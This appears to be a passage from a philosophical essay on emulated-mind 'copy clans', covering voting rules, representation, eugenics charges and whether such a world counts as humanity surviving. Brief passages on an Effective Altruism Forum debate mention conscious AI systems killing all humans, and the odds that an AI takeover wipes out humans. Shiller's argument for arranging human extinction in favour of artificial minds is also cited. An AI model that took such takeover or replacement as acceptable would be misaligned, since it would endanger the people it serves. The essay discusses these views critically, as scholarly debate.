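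Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a person who makes duplicates might have to share one vote with them. Another possibility is to give a vote to each long-lived copy with at least ten years of separate experience. The table compares the results for the 1,000-clan example, assuming eight billion biological humans and a trillion emulations that all run at a thousand times human speed, with one in every thousand emulations being such a long-lived copy.

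| Voting rule | All clans together | Largest clan | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per running mind | 99.2% | 13.3% | 0.8% |
| Votes weighted by speed | More than 99.99% | 13.4% | 0.0008% |
| One vote per copy with ten years of separate experience | 11% | 1.5% | 89% |
| One vote per original, shared by the clan | One vote in 8 million | One vote in 8 billion | Nearly all |

Counting only long-lived copies would not work as a compromise for long. At these speeds, a new copy would qualify in less than four days, and its hardware would cost about $1,000. A clan with $1 billion to spend could add a million voters a week, and only a limit on copying would stop it. Bostrom and Shulman reach the same conclusion about minds made in bulk to support a cause, arguing that either one person, one vote has to change or the law has to regulate the creation of such minds.

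Of these rules, only a shared vote gives a clan no extra political power for making more copies. If each copy is a person, it also leaves a trillion people with as much political power as a village. Shulman and Bostrom warn that privileging humans over digital minds might turn out to be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. They allow that very alien minds might be owed different treatment because of real differences, but they consider whole brain emulations too similar to us for this to apply. Bostrom and Shulman still think two beings can have the same moral status and different legal rights. For example, the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive to make them.

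Most of these rules leave the clans to compete mainly with one another. Hanson expects that shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of cities and firms, making lobbying and policy changes expensive, and that emulations may try many ways to curb them. If clan members voted alike, the 24 largest clans in the example would have a majority. But clans may well divide, since political opinions can change with experience, and they would then have less power. Still, Hanson thinks clans will be units of politics, as they are of finance and legal liability, and will avoid having their members argue with one another.

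He also lists random juries of voters among the institutions emulations might use. A lottery drawn from the whole population would not help much, because a jury of 12 would have about an even chance of including at least two members of the largest clan. Limiting the lottery to one juror from each clan would restore the variety among the originals but leave out everyone else.

Hanson's world would have one form of accountability that we lack. A ruler who claims to have secret reasons for a decision can put a copy of himself in a sealed computer, which Hanson calls a safe, with a copy of a sceptical citizen. The ruler's copy explains the secret, the citizen's copy sends out only a yes or no, and then both copies end. The citizen learns whether she would agree if she knew what the ruler knows, without learning the secret. Bostrom and Shulman describe a similar inspector who examines a private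 computer and then forgets everything except whether a crime is taking place. A biological human would have no copy of herself to put in the safe, so she would have to trust the answer of someone else's copy.

A journalist who interviewed Hanson about the book in 2016 called it an "efficiency utopia" and complained that it treats democracy as inefficient. The institutions Hanson lists include selling votes and citizenship, which would give the richest more influence. Biological humans might do better under that system than under elections as long as they owned much of the economy.

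### Acting for people who did not choose them

Someone can act for others without their authority, as a guardian acts for a child. Clans that ran the world might represent uncopied people in this way if the clans looked after them, which would take very few resources. Shulman and Bostrom consider how to divide resources between humans and digital minds that can turn resources into welfare far more efficiently. For someone who wants the greatest total welfare, giving 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans is almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. For ordinary humans, that split may be more than 90% as desirable as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

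Such an arrangement would be hard to sustain once its beneficiaries are outnumbered. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds who want to uphold it. They ask whether it would be wrong to engineer a mind's preferences to guarantee its agreement, and they note that people would probably find it controversial to do this to human children through their genes. Clans could avoid part of this objection. If some volunteers already kept promises to the weak, an authority could copy them instead of engineering anyone's preferences.

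Such copies would still be trustees whom their beneficiaries couldn't dismiss. Shulman and Bostrom compare protecting biological humans to protecting other minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. That comparison is a respectable reason for the clans to be kind, but people can protect rhinos without representing them in the way that elected officials represent voters. Pitkin required someone who acts for others to be responsive to them, and uncopied people would have few ways to make the clans respond.

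### As heirs

People often take up traditions from others they neither descend from nor much resemble, so a group doesn't have to be a representative sample of a people to carry on its traditions. Arabic-speaking scholars studied and extended Greek medicine and philosophy, and Latin Christendom learned a good deal of Aristotle from them. Ned Maddrell, usually regarded as the last native speaker of Manx, died in 1974, but enthusiasts had learned the language from elderly speakers and recordings, and some children on the Isle of Man now grow up speaking it.

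A few originals could best represent humanity by handing on its culture. They could pass on anything that outsiders are able to learn, including mathematics, scores, recipes and most of what is in libraries, and they would have far more time to study it than we do. They would do worse with whatever people never wrote down and have to learn from one another, and much of the loss of culture described earlier would be of this kind. The enthusiasts who revived Manx needed recordings, old people to correct them, and children to teach. An original from elsewhere who was learning such a language would need the recordings and the corrections before its last speakers died, and employers would have little reason to pay for this.

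The originals' memories would also include other people. A scanned surgeon remembers how her teacher held a scalpel, what her grandmother used to sing, and what her husband told her in confidence. None of them agreed to have these things copied into a billion minds. A similar problem arose with HeLa, because a person's genome reveals facts about her relatives. In 2013, researchers published the HeLa genome without the Lacks family's knowledge. After the family objected, the US National Institutes of Health agreed that researchers would have to request access from a six-person committee that included two family members. Memories reveal much more about other people than a genome does, so thousands of people could reasonably claim a seat on a similar committee for each original.

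Heirs also change the traditions they inherit, and it isn't obvious who in a copy clan would have the right to do so. Hanson thinks traditional religions can continue among emulations but will need to clarify their doctrines on the deaths and sins of copies. Jewish public prayer, for example, requires a quorum of ten adults. Someone would have to decide whether ten copies of one man are enough, and whether a copy inherits the guilt for what its original did. If none of the originals had the authority to decide such questions, a clan could ask biological rabbis, or it could decide for itself and claim to be continuing the same tradition.

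A copied population might not want to carry the tradition. Hanson expects one division among emulations to be between those who remember the human era and those who don't. Those who remember it could regard themselves as keepers of something that belonged to everyone. The astronauts who landed on the Moon in 1969 left a plaque saying that they came "for all mankind", and much of the world was willing to see the two American pilots that way. They were symbols in Pitkin's sense, and a symbol works only as long as people accept it. A later generation of copies trained from childhood for particular jobs may know of a thousand famous founders and see no reason to think of the other eight billion people.

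### Torres's charge of eugenics

In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) accuses much of Silicon Valley of wanting to replace our species. The eugenicists of the 20th century wanted certain human groups to dominate others, but Torres argues that transhumanists want an entirely new species to take over, and that "digital eugenicists" want to abandon biology altogether by uploading minds or building artificial ones. One of Torres's examples is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who signed up with a company that plans to preserve his brain for uploading. Torres also objects that supporters of such plans call the successors "human" so that they can claim to oppose human extinction.

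The word "eugenics" fits populations copied from a few people better than it fits most of the plans Torres attacks, though Torres doesn't discuss such populations. Eugenicists wanted people with supposedly superior inherited qualities to supply more of the next generation. Employers who copy only the most productive people would do this far more thoroughly than any breeding programme could, because a copy inherits every quality of its original. Haldane's proposal to clone people of proven ability had the same aim.

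Torres also argues that an upload would not be the person who was scanned, since one of two copies could die while the other lived on. Parfit would agree that the copies can't both be you but deny that this matters much. The dispute hardly affects whether copies resemble us or can carry on what we made, since a faithful copy has the same traits and knowledge whether or not it is the same person. It matters more if the copies are supposed to act as our deputies. If voters elect a senator and she becomes a thousand copies, somebody has to decide which of them, if any, holds the seat.

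The main defence against the charge of eugenics is that nobody would have to be forced. Governments in the 20th century sterilised hundreds of thousands of people against their will, and the Nazi regime also murdered disabled people. The employers in Hanson's scenario would leave everybody free to have children, and he expects biological humans to grow rich. Employers would want the best accountant for the price, as they do now, and wouldn't have to believe that the people they didn't copy were worth less.

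This is a good answer to the claim that copying a few people would repeat the crimes of the eugenicists, but a weaker answer to the claim that it would produce an outcome they wanted. A population selected for its inherited abilities is the same whether a ministry or a labour market selected it. The defence also depends on Hanson being right about how employers would behave. In Caplan's version, owners choose docile people, keep their copies as property, and punish those who fail, which would be a breeding programme for slaves and worse than the word "eugenics" suggests.

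A different reply is that every existing people began with a few unrepresentative founders. The settlers of Pitcairn Island in 1790 were nine mutineers from a British naval ship and fewer than 20 Polynesians, some of whom the mutineers had abducted. They were a poor sample of either Britain or Tahiti, and nobody in either place had sent them, but their descendants are a people with their own language. Political founders were often unrepresentative too. The 55 delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 to write the US Constitution were all white men, most of them well off and many of them slave owners, yet their text begins with "We the People". No nation could meet a requirement that its founders be a fair sample and have everyone's consent.

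The reply shows that an unrepresentative beginning does not necessarily discredit everything that follows. But Pitcairn's founders did not displace the rest of humanity, and where settlers did displace the people already living in a place, the comparison supports Torres. The founders of nations also died, and their descendants married outsiders, so each generation resembled them less. In a clan population, billions of copies of the founders would still be alive and voting on every change to the rules the founders had set.

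The US Constitution came to represent more of "We the People" because those it had left out, or their descendants, gained the vote and changed it. Clans could likewise come to represent more of humanity if they kept scanning new people and shared power with them. But Hanson expects the leading clans to discriminate against the others.

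## Whether the outcome counts as humanity surviving

Suppose the last biological human dies and a trillion emulations, copied from a thousand people, carry on. Whether humanity has survived depends on what "humanity" means, and philosophers who write about extinction use the word in several ways. Under most of their definitions, the answer is the same whether the emulations were copied from one person or a million.

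### Our species and our bodies

On the plainest definition, humanity is all the human beings alive, and it goes extinct when the last of them dies. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, expects that a person picked at random would say something like this. An emulation is a program and belongs to no biological species, so on this definition humanity would end with the last human death even if engineers had scanned all eight billion of us beforehand.

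Torres calls the death of our species "terminal extinction", and calls it "final extinction" if we also leave no successors. A world of copy clans would be a terminal extinction but not a final one, because the clans would be our successors.

Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She argues that if uploads replaced us, humanity would have ended, even if they could do everything we can. She does not see intelligent life continuing without humans as any better than human extinction.

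Finneron-Burns accepts that anyone who says this must explain why bodies matter. Her answer draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. From the point of view of the cosmos, it may not matter whether humans or robots write the symphonies, but we may care that our own kind writes them. She applies this argument to both artificial intelligence and emulations, but it is more convincing for artificial intelligence. A woman who became an emulation would still remember growing up with her brother, and he might feel closer to her than to a stranger with a body. Once no biological humans were left, emulations would be the only people with any feelings about their own kind.

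On Finneron-Burns's definition, replacement by emulations is extinction however varied they are, so the number of originals matters only to people who already count emulations as part of humanity. The number would matter on her definition if the copies were biological clones. A billion clones of ten people could reason, make music and enjoy life, but she would have to decide whether they could sustain a culture.

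### Intelligent life and moral agents

Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. He sees no reason to think that the biological idea of a species matches what we have reason to value. He argues that it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer breed with people like us.

Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* compares his definition with that of Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*. Ord talks about humanity because humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons. He says that if we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" should include them.

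A population copied from one person would meet Bostrom's definition, since every copy would be intelligent and would have come from Earth. A civilisation of artificial minds that were not copied from humans would also meet it. Convergence Analysis prefers "humanity or its descendants", because another intelligent species might evolve here after we had gone, and its future would not be ours. Emulations fit that wording too, even if they all descend from one person.

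For Ord, one original is enough if that person responds to moral reasons. If one person in a hundred doesn't, a single original picked at random would fail this test 1% of the time, while the chance that ten would all fail is one in a hundred billion billion. The bigger threat is that employers might stop every clan from meeting this definition at once. Ord has in mind beings who can examine the world and decide to do what is best. An employer who deleted any copy that refused an order, and started another from an earlier state, would be removing that ability.

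In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, held a week of debate on whether extra effort should go to reducing the chance of "our" extinction or to improving the futures in which we survive. *Announcing*, the post that set the terms, defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life. The organiser chose this definition because they thought most of the value we can expect probably lies in worlds where digital minds flourish and matter morally.

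The organiser later added a case that had troubled readers, in which conscious AI systems kill all the humans and then live good lives. Under the debate's definition this isn't extinction, and the organiser decided to treat that result as intended.

Participants still found the definition hard to apply. One thought an AI takeover would wipe out humans only about a third of the time, so this participant's vote depended on whether the other takeovers counted as extinction. The organiser agreed that the definition needed work.

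A world of copy clans counts as survival in this debate, however few people were copied. Someone who dreaded a future copied from one person would therefore have had to vote for improving futures, alongside people who feared an immortal dictator. But a footnote allows an exception. People often treat a small population that lasts a short time as an extinction, because its value is close to zero compared with other futures. By the same reasoning, anyone who thought a billion copies of one man were worth hardly more than one man could also call that outcome an extinction.

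### Humanity as something valuable in itself

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, considers two reasons for ensuring that we survive. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which he defends, is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to such value is to keep humanity going. According to Finneron-Burns, Frick finds this value in our capacities for complex language, rational thought, morality, art, music and science, and in our sense of history.

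A single original could have nearly all of these. Frick also holds that we can cherish and protect something without wanting more instances of it, so it should matter little to him whether a clan has a thousand members or a billion. Finneron-Burns thinks the comparison with cherished objects fails because humans die. We can value the Great Sphinx without building another, but a forest lasts only if new trees replace the old ones.

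Her forest is also a good model for copy clans. A timber company can replace a wood with millions of trees cloned from a few parents. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization counts timber plantations as forest, and many conservationists object. Both sides agree that the land has trees on it, but they disagree about whether the word "forest" should also require the variety that makes a forest worth protecting. The disagreement about copy clans is similar.

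Frick mentions one way humanity could fade while humans went on. He imagines separate generations, each starting from scratch without knowing that any earlier one existed. He says that in this case the species survives but that much of what we mean by humanity has gone.

Even a single copy clan would not start like that, since its members would remember the human era and could read our books. Copy clans might get closer to it later. If a clan did nearly all its work with copies restarted from one saved state, each copy would know the world's history up to the day the clan saved that state, but nothing its predecessors had done since unless somebody briefed it. A million clans run like this would have less of a continuing history than ten clans of long-lived copies who taught and argued with one another.

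Frick also says that we have reason to ensure that humanity "survives in a flourishing state", not merely that it "grimly soldiers on". Finneron-Burns cannot tell whether he thinks humanity would end if it stopped flourishing or would only lose its value. She raises the same problem with two cases, a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason and a world in which every life is wretched. If Caplan is right that owners would enslave their emulations, copying a million people instead of a few would not prevent the second case.

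The table assumes that no biological humans are left and that the copies lead decent lives.

| Definition of humanity | One original | Ten | A thousand | A million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our biological species | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |
| Finneron-Burns: bodies, reason, culture and flourishing | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |
| Bostrom: Earth-originating intelligent life | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
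| Ord: moral agents | Survives if the original responds to moral reasons | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Frick: capacities and a sense of history | Survives, with one person's memories | Survives, with ten people's memories | Survives, with some living traditions | Survives, with many living traditions |

Only the last row changes much with the number of originals, and it changes by degrees.

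### Small groups of survivors

Finneron-Burns's case Last Man Standing seems to show that numbers matter. A catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive and have children but can't rebuild the population. A classical utilitarian would see more value in a few happy lives than in none, but Finneron-Burns suspects that most of us would ask what the point was. She also suspects that people who work to prevent existential catastrophes would not be reassured by the survival of a few happy people. Bostrom agrees that a small population living miserably would be an existential catastrophe.

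The couple's problem is that their numbers cannot recover. In Genesis, eight people survive the flood and their descendants fill the earth, and readers take this to mean that humanity goes on. Biologists likewise count the black-footed ferret as having survived, although all the living ones descend from seven. The geneticists who believe that our ancestors once numbered 1,280 say that those ancestors came close to extinction, and count us as the same lineage.

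Parfit's comparison shows even more clearly that the survival of a small fraction of people can be enough for humanity to survive. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. A later study found that most people do answer as he expected, the Prindle Institute (2022) reports.

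Killing 99% of the people now alive would leave about 80 million, but Parfit's reasoning does not depend on that figure. Parfit (2017) later wrote that it would probably be very much worse if there were no future people, given what our successors could achieve here and elsewhere in the galaxy over the next million or billion years. A thousand survivors who could recover would preserve that future almost as well as 80 million.

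These cases are a reason to think that having few founders doesn't by itself rule out survival. But Noah's family, the ferrets and the survivors of Parfit's war all have young who differ from their parents, whereas a clan could go on copying its founder. The cases therefore support counting the clans as humanity only to the extent that the clans go on producing new kinds of people.

Parfit was also ranking outcomes by how bad they were, and people who reject his ranking may not care how many originals there are. Torres (2025) sorts views about extinction into three groups in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad. If the uncopied majority had few children and died peacefully in old age, an equivalence theorist would see nothing wrong, no matter who replaced them. Further-loss theorists, including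 Parfit, also count what the future would have contained, so they need to know what a thousand clans would achieve. Pro-extinctionists think our disappearance would be an improvement. Finneron-Burns cites Derek Shiller, who argues that we should arrange our own extinction once artificial minds could live much better lives with the same resources.

### Drawing a line

If a million originals are enough for humanity to have survived, then 999,999 must be enough too, because one person fewer can hardly make the difference. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a single original is enough. Someone who is sure that the copies of one person are not humanity can run the argument in reverse, adding one original at a time, and conclude that eight billion would not be enough either. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap, because the same steps show that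 one grain of sand makes a heap or that no number of grains does.

Finneron-Burns raises the problem in a footnote about Last Man Standing. She takes the lack of an answer as further evidence that humanity is not just a collection of humans, and suggests that what humans can do is a better guide. The difficulty remains, because abilities and achievements also come in degrees. One could also ask how much science, or how many songs, a population needs to count as humanity.

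Parfit argued that the question "Am I about to die?" need not always have a yes or no answer, though most of us believe it must. His reason was that persons exist only in the way that nations do. Between 1795 and 1918 there was no independent Polish state, but millions of people spoke Polish and hoped for one. Someone who knows this and still asks whether Poland existed then is asking how to use a word. Humanity is much more like a nation than a person is, so once we know who the members of a thousand clans are, what they remember and how they live, there may be no further fact about whether they are humanity.

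People who write laws or treaties might still need a number, and the right one would depend on what they wanted to keep. The table uses figures from earlier sections, and its middle rows are for originals picked by lottery.

| What the originals should preserve | Originals needed |
|---|---|
| Earth-originating intelligent life | 1 |
| 99% of heterozygosity, if all contribute equally | 50 |
| A gene version that makes up 0.1% of the copies of its gene, with 95% probability | About 1,500 |
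| A way of thinking found in one person in 10,000, with 95% probability | About 30,000 |
| At least one member of a people of 60,000, such as the Rendille, with 95% probability | About 400,000 |
| A thousand speakers of each of 7,000 languages, chosen deliberately | Up to 7 million |

Hanson's figure of a thousand originals is comfortably enough for the first two rows but too few for the rest. A law setting a minimum number of originals would also have to cover how much each one was copied. Otherwise, if it required a million originals, employers could run most of them for an hour and then archive them. If ten of the million supplied 99% of the running minds, the effective number of originals would be about ten.

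### Survival without most of what made it worthwhile

One way to avoid the heap paradox is to say that having few originals makes humanity's survival worse but doesn't undo it. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and Bostrom's definition includes both extinction and a permanent and drastic loss of potential. Humanity could therefore survive as a thousand clans and still have suffered an existential catastrophe. "Drastic" is also vague, but the vagueness does less harm here, just as doctors can call a burn severe without saying how many square centimetres make it so.

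This position agrees with the ordinary judgement about Noah and the ferrets. It also makes our judgement of the outcome depend on how much of our potential is missing. Following the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, Parfit describes people who think that the highest achievements in science, art and progress towards a just worldwide community matter most. A thousand clans might do very well at science. Their success in art would depend partly on whether they ran short of different perspectives. Their claim to be a just community would be weak if they had come to dominate by pushing everybody else aside.

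Replacing a varied population with copies could lose almost all of its value. In the earlier illustration of the Saturation View, a trillion minds in a thousand equal clans had between 0.1% and almost all of the value of a trillion different minds. We can ask a version of Parfit's question by comparing a trillion different people, a trillion copies of a thousand people, and nobody at all. At the 0.1% figure, replacing the different people with copies would lose 999 times as much value as then losing the copies. Someone who believed this would have to say that humanity had survived in a world almost as bad as an empty one.

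Defenders can reply that the word "survival" doesn't matter as long as we count the loss correctly, but the word affects what people work on. A government that had promised to prevent extinction could say it had kept its promise if the only people left were copies of one accountant. In the forum's debate, the same outcome would have counted as a future in which "we" survive. The position is defensible only if people stop treating survival as the main goal and ask what kind of survival it is.

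On one view, humanity survives if our descendants are intelligent and can reason about right and wrong. The hardest case for this view is a trillion copies of one accountant, all restarted each morning from the same saved state. The view implies that humanity would have survived, which many people will find impossible to believe. But much of what is wrong with the example comes from the restarts. If the copies lived long lives, quarreled, founded towns and disagreed about what their original would have wanted, it would be much easier to see them as a strange continuation of humanity.

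### The claim that only a remnant is left

On the opposing view, humanity consists of thousands of peoples, each with a language and a way of life. If only copies of a few individuals were left, humanity would have ended and the copies would be a remnant of it.

A people can end while some of its members are still alive. In 1911, a man whom anthropologists called Ishi came out of the hills near Oroville in California. Settlers had killed most of the Yahi, and he was the last of them. The Yahi had already ended as a people, because he had nobody left to speak to. Copying him would have preserved some of what was lost when he died, but it would not have restored the Yahi. In his language, men used one form of speech with other men and another with women, so a billion emulated Ishis would have had no one to use the second with. The Genocide Convention of 1948 reflects the same idea, since it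 covers forcibly transferring children from one group to another, even if all the children live.

The philosopher Toby Handfield gives a reason why this loss might matter more than the survival of the species. He argues that our main reasons for delaying extinction are partial, coming from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. Impartial reasons may exist, but he expects them eventually to favour ending the species. If he is right, the last Rendille parents would want Rendille life to continue. Copies of a thousand strangers would then satisfy hardly any of the parents' reasons, though they would satisfy many of the strangers' own.

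Critics of existential risk research have made a related complaint. *Calamity Theory*, in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy*, objects that Bostrom's early classification sets the bar for existential risk needlessly high, because it puts planetary-scale violence in a lesser category if humanity as a whole could recover. Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, sees a gap between transhumanists' professed concern for all of humanity and what their universal notion of humanity implies in practice. A definition of survival that copies of one person can satisfy is the extreme case of what both object to, because thousands of peoples could disappear without affecting whether "we" had survived.

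The remnant view is right about what the peoples would lose, but it has trouble showing that humanity would have ended. Languages have been dying for thousands of years, and nobody thinks we are already a remnant. If everybody alive gradually and willingly adopted one language and one way of life, something precious would be lost, but eight billion people would still have their families, friendships and work. It would be very odd to say that they were no longer humanity. If cultural loss alone wouldn't end humanity in that case, it can't be the whole reason why a population of a thousand clans would no longer be humanity.

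A supporter could add that the clans descend from only a few people, and that this, together with the cultural loss, ends humanity. This is the strongest version of the view, and it explains why the clans seem worse than the world with one language. The story of Noah is still a problem for it, because his family founded a population after nearly all other families and customs had disappeared. A supporter could say that Noah's descendants were a new humanity, but most people would say they were the old one starting again.

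Even the word "remnant" doesn't clearly favour this position. In the Hebrew Bible, Isaiah promises that a remnant of Israel will return, and Israel survives as a people through those who do. Whether the clans were a remnant in this sense or only leftovers would depend partly on whether they wanted to carry on what the others had begun.

### If biological humans live on

If biological humans were still alive, none of these definitions would count the outcome as extinction. In Hanson's scenario, they keep some property and live away from the emulations' cities. Finneron-Burns could then say that humanity had survived in biological form, alongside a trillion minds of another kind. Supporters of the remnant view could point to living Turkana and Rendille people. The number of people copied would still affect who held power and what most of the population was like.

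This could change slowly, without anyone being harmed. If women had 1.5 children on average, and 2.1 were needed to keep the population stable, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before. Eight billion people would fall below a thousand after about 47 generations, or roughly 1,400 years. Long before that, emulations running a thousand times faster than us would have experienced hundreds of thousands of years. If the last few thousand humans lived in a reserve, with no say in events and no way to recover, Finneron-Burns's view would face a larger version of Last Man Standing.

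### If everyone's scan is in an archive

The case changes more if somebody scans all eight billion people and stores the scans, even if only a thousand of them become clans. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe requires a permanent loss, and this loss would not be permanent while the stored people could still be restarted. Whole villages could be restarted together, and on Parfit's view of survival, each person would have lost no more than the time in between.

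Restarting the stored people would also be cheap. At the $100 a year assumed earlier for a mind at normal speed, running eight billion people would cost $800 billion a year. Running a trillion emulations at a thousand times that speed would already cost $100,000 trillion a year, so restarting everyone would add 0.0008%. The obstacle would be the clans, who might prefer to leave these people in storage because they would want jobs, votes and perhaps their property back.

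An archive can also fail. If there is a 1% chance each year that it is lost to fire, war or a deliberate decision, it has an even chance of lasting 69 years and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand. Keeping several independent copies would greatly reduce the risk of losing it by accident, but someone could still decide to delete them all. As long as the archive is intact and somebody is able and willing to use it, copying only a few people is better described as a risk to humanity's potential than as the destruction of that potential.

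If every running mind stopped, eight billion scans in a vault would not be alive, because stored scans do not think or feel. But a single clan could look after the archive for everyone else and open it. A world of copies made from one person, with a full archive, might therefore have better prospects than one with copies of a thousand people and no archive.

None of this would satisfy Finneron-Burns unless engineers could also make bodies for the people in the archive. The archive would also contain only people who were alive at the time of scanning, so it would leave out their unborn children and grandchildren and everything those descendants might have changed.

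### If the concentration is temporary

Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two, but at a thousand times human speed, two calendar years are 2,000 years of experience, about as long as the time since the Roman emperor Augustus. Customs, religions and property rights that the clans developed in that time would be ancient to everybody living under them, so the era might differ from a short bottleneck with few originals.

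Ending the concentration would also require other people, such as biological humans who agreed to be scanned, people from an archive, or new minds that the clans had as children or designed. Without them, the end of Hanson's era would change what the clans were like but add no one else to the population.

Expansion into space could make the clans' brief dominance permanent. One commenter in the forum's debate expects self-replicating space probes to supply nearly all the resources our successors ever use, so that the probes' contents matter most. If clans launched the probes during their two years of dominance, the probes would carry copies of the same thousand people. Later arrivals from a more varied Earth would find the nearest stars already settled.

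| What else is true | Has our species survived? | Is it an existential catastrophe? | Is only a remnant left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody remains but a thousand clans | No | Possibly, if the loss of potential is large and permanent | Yes, on the view that peoples constitute humanity |
| Biological humans live on in large numbers | Yes | Only if they can no longer affect a much worse future | Not while their communities last |
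| Everyone's scan is in an archive that the clans can restart | No | Not yet | Yes, until someone restarts the communities |
| Many more people become originals within a few years | Depends on whether any keep their bodies | Probably not, unless the early clans have locked in their control | Only for peoples whom nobody scanned |
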